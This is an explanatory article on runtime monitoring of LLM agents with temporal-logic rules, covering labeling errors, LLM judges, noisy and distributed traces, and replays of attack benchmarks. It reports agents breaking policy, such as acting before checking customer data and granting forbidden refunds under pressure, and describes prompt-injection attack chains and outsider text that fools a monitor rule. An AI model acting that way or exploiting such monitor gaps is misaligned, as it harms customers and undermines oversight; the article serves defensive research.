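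The third set shows how much a result can depend on one rule. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, scores customer-service agents by whether the database is in the right state at the end. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs by four models against 37 policy rules. They counted how many tasks a model solved in all four attempts, and how many it solved four times without breaking any rule. For Claude 3.7, they got:

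| Domain | Solved four times | Without any violation | Without any violation, ignoring one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25% | 0% | 19% |

The rule in the last column forbids messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97–99% of its otherwise successful runs, so the zeros are correct but mostly reflect this formatting habit. Without this rule, almost all of Claude 3.7's reliable successes in retail were also free of violations.

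The remaining gaps are more worrying. GPT-4.1 solved 40% of airline tasks in all four attempts, but only 28% without a violation. In 46% of its successful telecom runs, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage. A score based only on the final database would not show this kind of shortcut, but a temporal rule can detect it.

### Would stronger models gain less?

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or 2025 that are no longer current (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). The tests of AgentLTL and MENTOR include models from 2026, but not the strongest ones.

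In these experiments, more capable models generally broke fewer rules without a monitor, so monitors had less to correct. On the τ-bench retail tasks, the share of unguarded runs that kept to the policy was 23% for Qwen3-8B, 38% for Qwen3-32B and 92% for GPT-5. In Anand and colleagues' tests on the bank tasks from SOPBench, which they call AgentOrca, MENTOR raised the share of tasks solved in all five runs from 0% to 76% for the older Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 82% to 90% for the newer Qwen3.6 27B. On ordinary tasks, the best current models would probably gain less from a gate than most of the models in these studies.

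Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer presses for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on another person's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept to the policy in 93% of ordinary retail runs, but without a guard it did so in only 24% of these tasks. It completed the harmful request in 29% of them without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

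## How far can the monitor trust the events it reads?

So far, we have assumed that the trace is accurate. In practice, other software produces the trace the monitor reads, and that trace can be wrong. A refund is easy to recognize from the tool call, but it takes interpretation to decide whether a supervisor who writes "fine, but only this once" has approved one.

The labeling function makes these decisions. According to Alamdari and colleagues, it can be a classifier, a unit test, a human reviewer or a language model, among other things. It often needs the earlier conversation, because a reply like "yes, go ahead" means little without the question it answers.

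### One missed approval

Suppose the supervisor approves the refund in a chat message and the labeling function doesn't recognize the message as an approval. The monitor then evaluates the approval rule, (¬refund) W approve, on a trace whose second position has no label:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | lookup | approve | refund | lookup |
| What the monitor reads | lookup | – | refund | lookup |
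| Correct verdict | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied |
| Monitor's verdict | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | permanently violated | permanently violated |

The monitor has applied the rule correctly, but to a trace that is missing the approval because the labeling function didn't recognize it. The verdict is permanent because the rule requires approval before the refund, and no later event can change that order. A gate would keep rejecting the approved refund until the labeling function recognized an approval.

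The opposite error costs the company more. If the labeling function mislabels a refusal as an approval, the rule becomes permanently satisfied, and the gate allows every refund for the rest of the session.

Under the confirmation rule, a later event can undo the effect of a labeling error. If the labeling function misses a confirmation, the rule stays currently violated only until the monitor reads another one. But if the function misses the refund itself, the monitor never checks for a confirmation and can't detect that none arrives.

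### Language models as labelers and as judges

TRAC, the monitoring system of Alamdari and colleagues, separates recognizing events from reasoning about their order. After each agent step, the labeling function lists the propositions that hold, and an ordinary program updates the formula by progression. The alternative is an LLM judge, which reads the log and the rules in English and decides whether the agent broke a rule.

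Under TRAC's soundness theorem, once the monitor reports that a rule is violated or satisfied, no continuation of the run can make that verdict wrong. The theorem assumes that the labeling function never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. A single omission, such as the missed approval, can make the verdict false. Labeling noise is one reason for the TRAC variant that resets a rule after each definite verdict, since one bad label could otherwise leave the rule permanently marked as violated.

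Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with LLM judges in three simulated environments: a delivery problem called Trucks, a cooking game in TextWorld, and science experiments in ScienceWorld. They gave several LLM agents a task and a list of rules, such as "deliver package 2 before package 1" or "after entering a room, look around in the next step". TRAC and the judges then searched the agents' logs for violations. Some judges received only the log and the rules, others also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third group also received the correct propositions for every step.

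Across 40 runs, TRAC with a language model as labeler had the highest F₁ score in all three environments. Even with a small labeler, it scored higher than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct propositions didn't reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty seems to have been following the order of events rather than recognizing them.

The scoring somewhat favored TRAC because the correct answers came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels, so it could lose points only through labeling errors. A judge lost points whenever it read an English rule differently from the formula, even if its reading was reasonable.

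The labelers' accuracy varied more between environments than between models:

| Environment | Accuracy of the six labelers |
|---|---|
| Trucks | 77–79% |
| TextWorld | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | 98–99% |

In Trucks, larger models were hardly better than Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. This may be because many of the Trucks rules concern the state of the truck, such as whether a loading area is free, which depends on earlier actions as well as the current one.

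A labeler that is 98% accurate can still cause many wrong verdicts. If its errors were independent, it would label 50 propositions in a row correctly only about 36% of the time. Most errors may not affect any verdict, but a single one can make the approval rule fail.

### Why judges lose track

To study temporal reasoning separately, Alamdari and colleagues generated random traces with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The labels were obvious, and a model couldn't guess later events from how the world usually works. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The simple rule required event A and, at some later point, event B:

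F(A ∧ X F B)

The complex rule combined 16 alternative sequences of events in one branching formula. The researchers then made the task harder in three ways:

- They increased the distance between the relevant events from 1 step to 1,000. On the simple rule, smaller models began to decline at a distance of about 10 and fell almost to chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models declined too.
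- They increased the number of rules from 1 to 20, all judged in one answer. Smaller models got worse even on simple rules, and the strongest ones on complex rules.
- They put several objects into each step, so that the model had to ignore more irrelevant facts. The results followed the same pattern.

Rewording the rules didn't reliably help. Among informal English, precise English, and precise English together with the LTL formula, no version was consistently better across models and rules.

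The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. Current models probably decline later. A model that can write and run code could also build a checker instead of reading a thousand steps itself, an option that Alamdari and colleagues leave to future work. A program would then do the temporal reasoning, as in TRAC.

### Intervening before a predicted violation

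An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. At each step, it samples several possible continuations of the agent's next three steps and counts how many break a rule. If the share exceeds a threshold, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five alternative outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the remaining formula, in English, to the agent's prompt and asks the agent to comply.
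- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose prompt contains only the rules and not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues tested each method in 40 runs per environment. They chose models that could follow the task but still broke rules fairly often. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced the violation rate without a significant loss of task performance. The best method varied, so a company would have to test which one suits its agent.

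The sampled continuations also leave out any new input the agent might receive during the next three steps. That suits a robot carrying out a plan better than a customer-service agent, whose customer may reply at any moment. Each prediction requires several extra model calls.

### What recorded runs leave out

Even a simple labeling function can't recover an event that nobody recorded. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how much this matters by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, the monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and controlling devices or changing settings. The rule for deletions, for example, is

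G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

Keywords in a tool's name determined its kind, so "cancel" marked a destructive action and "authorize" marked an approval. The recordings came from AgentDojo, R-Judge and STAC. STAC is a set of 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. The AgentDojo runs used GPT-4o without any defense.

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
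|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The flags on AgentDojo's harmless runs are false alarms of the same kind as in the refund example. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so O approved(a) is always false and the rule reduces to G ¬destructive(a). Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where ordinary customers also move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. ContrAgent's contracts, which checked where a call's target came from, had a false-positive rate of only 0.8% on AgentDojo.

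A warning also has to come early enough to be useful. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, no rule fired until the last harmful call itself.

The keywords also caused errors. The fragment "ack", meant to detect acknowledgments, matched unrelated Slack tools, and some tools that only read data counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. The temporal reasoning, however, caused no problems. On STAC, MonPoly, its formally verified version VeriMon and an independent monitor called DejaVu all flagged the same 347 chains.

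### Why the approvals are missing

An approval is a reply to a proposal, so the user must be able to send a message after the agent proposes something. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so there are no approvals to find, even with better labeling. STAC has 2.6 user messages per run on average, but the user grants permission before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 chains.

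The customer-service tasks of τ-bench, by contrast, average about seven user messages per run, and in 52.5% of 1,980 runs the user gives explicit permission before the agent changes anything. On such traces, the five rules could distinguish approved from unapproved actions. But τ-bench contains no labeled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure detection on it. The gap therefore comes from how people built the attack benchmarks, and a company running a live agent can avoid it by giving customers or supervisors a way to approve actions.

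None of the three attack collections includes timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test timed rules such as "approval within the last 24 hours". MonPoly correctly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours.

Where the recordings did contain useful history, more precise rules helped. One rule for the banking tasks flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, but false alarms also fell across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, where the new rule removed 75 and, being strictly narrower, added none.

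### Recording where a fact came from

Rules about past events raise a security problem because parts of a trace, such as emails and web pages, contain text by outsiders. An attacker may be able to write something there that the monitor mistakes for a trustworthy fact. Kekatos and colleagues showed that this could defeat a rule that trusted facts because of their format. When they tied each fact to the lookup that produced it, detection returned to its earlier level with no extra false alarms. The two versions of the rule gave identical results on traces without such an attack, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference. The fix covers only the kind of attack they tested, and it fails if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

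They propose that agent software record twelve fields for every event. The right-hand column shows what the refund agent's rules could do with them.

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| timestamp | require an approval within the last 24 hours |
| actor, tool, action | distinguish a supervisor's approval from a message by the agent |
| object, recipient | match an approval to refund 17 and its payee |
| approval_id | link each refund to the approval that allowed it |
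| source, trust_domain | accept an approval only from the approval system |
| session_id | separate today's events from earlier sessions |
| state_before, state_after | check whether the refund actually changed the balance |

The attack benchmarks record tools and actions, and some objects and recipients. They lack timestamps, approval and session identifiers, the two states and the trust domain. These fields should be easy to add, because the software has the information when it makes the call. But an approval_id field stays empty if nobody gets the chance to approve.

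### Errors at unknown positions

Events can also change on their way to the monitor. Ferguson and colleagues study four disturbances: an event gets lost, two neighboring events swap places, one event replaces another, or an event appears twice. Each can cause a false alarm for the refund agent. For example, the approval rule appears broken if "approve, refund" arrives as "refund, approve", and the logging rule appears broken if a properly logged refund arrives as "refund, refund, log".

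A monitor designed to account for the noise should check a different formula from the one the company cares about. Ferguson and colleagues call B a surrogate for A if, whenever the received trace satisfies B, the original trace must have satisfied A. The formula "false" is a surrogate for every formula but never triggers, so the aim is to find the weakest surrogate, which triggers whenever the received trace makes it certain that the original satisfied A.

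For rules that count events, they find it exactly. If up to l events may have been replaced, the weakest surrogate for "at least k refunds" is "at least k + l refunds". Suppose the company wants to alert a supervisor after three refunds, and up to two events may be wrong:

| Refunds in the received trace | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0 | the agent paid fewer than three |
| 1 to 4 | nothing certain |
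| 5 or more | the agent paid at least three |

Errors can be a much bigger problem for rules about order. If just one event at an unknown position may be wrong, the monitor can't tell from any received trace whether the approval rule was satisfied. The first event may really have been an approval, which would satisfy the rule, or a refund, which would break it. An average labeling accuracy such as TRAC's 98% doesn't limit the number of errors in a session, so the monitor can't use it to calculate a safe threshold.

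A monitor can trust events more when a second channel also records them. Suppose one channel may swap two neighboring events, another may replace a single event, and both deliver "approve, refund, confirm". Ferguson and colleagues prove that the first two events must then be correct, which neither channel could establish alone. If the first channel had swapped two events, the sequence would be wrong at two positions, but the second channel delivered the same sequence and can be wrong at only one.

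### Gaps at known positions

The monitor can conclude more if it knows where information is missing. LTL3 doesn't represent such gaps, because it assumes that the monitor has seen all past events and its third value covers only the unknown future. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) uses a value "unknown" that covers gaps in the past as well. Its traces contain known events with timestamps and, between them, intervals in which any number of events may have occurred, and the future is the last such interval.

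The logical connectives follow Kleene's three-valued logic. "True or unknown" is true and "false and unknown" is false, because the missing information couldn't change the result, whereas "false or unknown" remains unknown. At the refund, the approval rule requires O approve, an approval at or before that point:

| What the monitor knows | O approve at the refund |
|---|---|
| lookup, gap, refund | unknown |
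| the same, after learning that the gap held an approval | true |
| the same, after learning that the gap held no approval | false |
| approve, gap, refund | true |

In the session with the missed approval, this monitor would report "unknown" instead of a violation, provided it could detect that an event was missing. Sequence numbers can show this. If the lookup is number 0 and the refund is number 2, one event is missing, but if the refund is number 1, nothing happened in between. Sequence numbers don't help when an event arrives with the wrong label.

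Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap never reverses an earlier verdict of "true" or "false". The monitor can therefore process late messages in whatever order they arrive. Waiting to sort them would be simpler, but it could delay reporting a violation that the available messages already prove. If messages are delayed but never lost, the monitor eventually reports every violation. Their prototype handled hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the rule.

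The method can return "unknown" even when the answer is certain, for the same reason that "or" caused trouble in LTL3. If it is unknown whether an event was a refund, the method also evaluates "refund or not refund" as unknown, although it must be true. The company also has to decide what a gate should do with an unknown verdict. For refunds, the gate could hold the payment until the missing message arrives, and ask a person if the message takes too long.

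### Several agents without a shared clock

Basin and colleagues order events by timestamps, so their verdicts are only as reliable as the clocks. Suppose one agent approves refunds and another pays them, on computers whose clocks disagree. Then only the messages between the agents give a certain order between one agent's events and the other's. One event happened before another if the same agent performed it earlier, if the first sent a message that the second received, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

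When no causal chain connects the approval and the payment, either could have come first. *Monitoring Distributed Component-Based Systems* (2017) describes a lattice in which each path is a possible order of all events. In this example, the approval rule holds on some paths and fails on others.

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, asks instead what the deciding agent could have known. Causal Past Logic adapts an earlier logic called PT-DTL. It has the past operators Y and S, which follow one agent's own history, and an operator @ that switches to another agent. The formula

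@Approver(O approve)

is true for the paying agent if, at the latest event of the approving agent that it could know about, an approval had already occurred. An approval whose message is still on its way doesn't count, so the paying agent has to wait.

Bollig illustrates the logic with four agents that handle changes to software. Orchestrator hands out each change for review and proposes merges, TestRunner runs tests, Security looks for vulnerabilities, and Committer decides whether to merge a change. Part of Committer's condition is

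@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

which means that the tests have passed and that TestRunner has neither found a failure nor started on a new version since. Other parts check that the test result and the security scan concern the version up for merging. Suppose the tests pass and Committer learns of it. TestRunner then finds a failure, but Committer decides before that report arrives. The condition is true and the merge goes ahead. A monitor reading a central log sorted by time would have seen the failure first and blocked the merge.

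The central log gives the better answer if it is complete and available in time. But it would be unfair to blame Committer for ignoring a report it had not received. To prevent such merges, a company needs a different procedure, such as having Committer request TestRunner's current status before merging.

The agents evaluate these conditions without a central monitor, using vector clocks:

1. Each agent keeps a count for every agent, showing how many of that agent's events it can know about. It also stores the truth values of the relevant formulas, and any data they need, at the latest of those events.
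2. Every message carries the sender's counts and stored values.
3. The receiver compares the counts for each agent and adopts the sender's values where the sender's count is higher.

If two messages arrive out of order, the older one can't overwrite newer information, because its counts are no higher. Bollig proved that the computed value always agrees with the logic's definition and checked the core of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The proof covers only how information spreads, so if TestRunner wrongly records a pass, Committer's condition will still evaluate to true.

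In the four-agent software example, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a test with 16 conditions, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes as the number of agents rose from 2 to 32, so this overhead may matter for large groups of agents that exchange many short messages.

Bollig also had GPT-6 Astra write conditions for two small workflows, three times each, from short English descriptions. All six final versions were correct. In one attempt, the model first placed S outside the @ operator, which applied the condition to the wrong agent's history, but it found the mistake with its own tests and corrected it.
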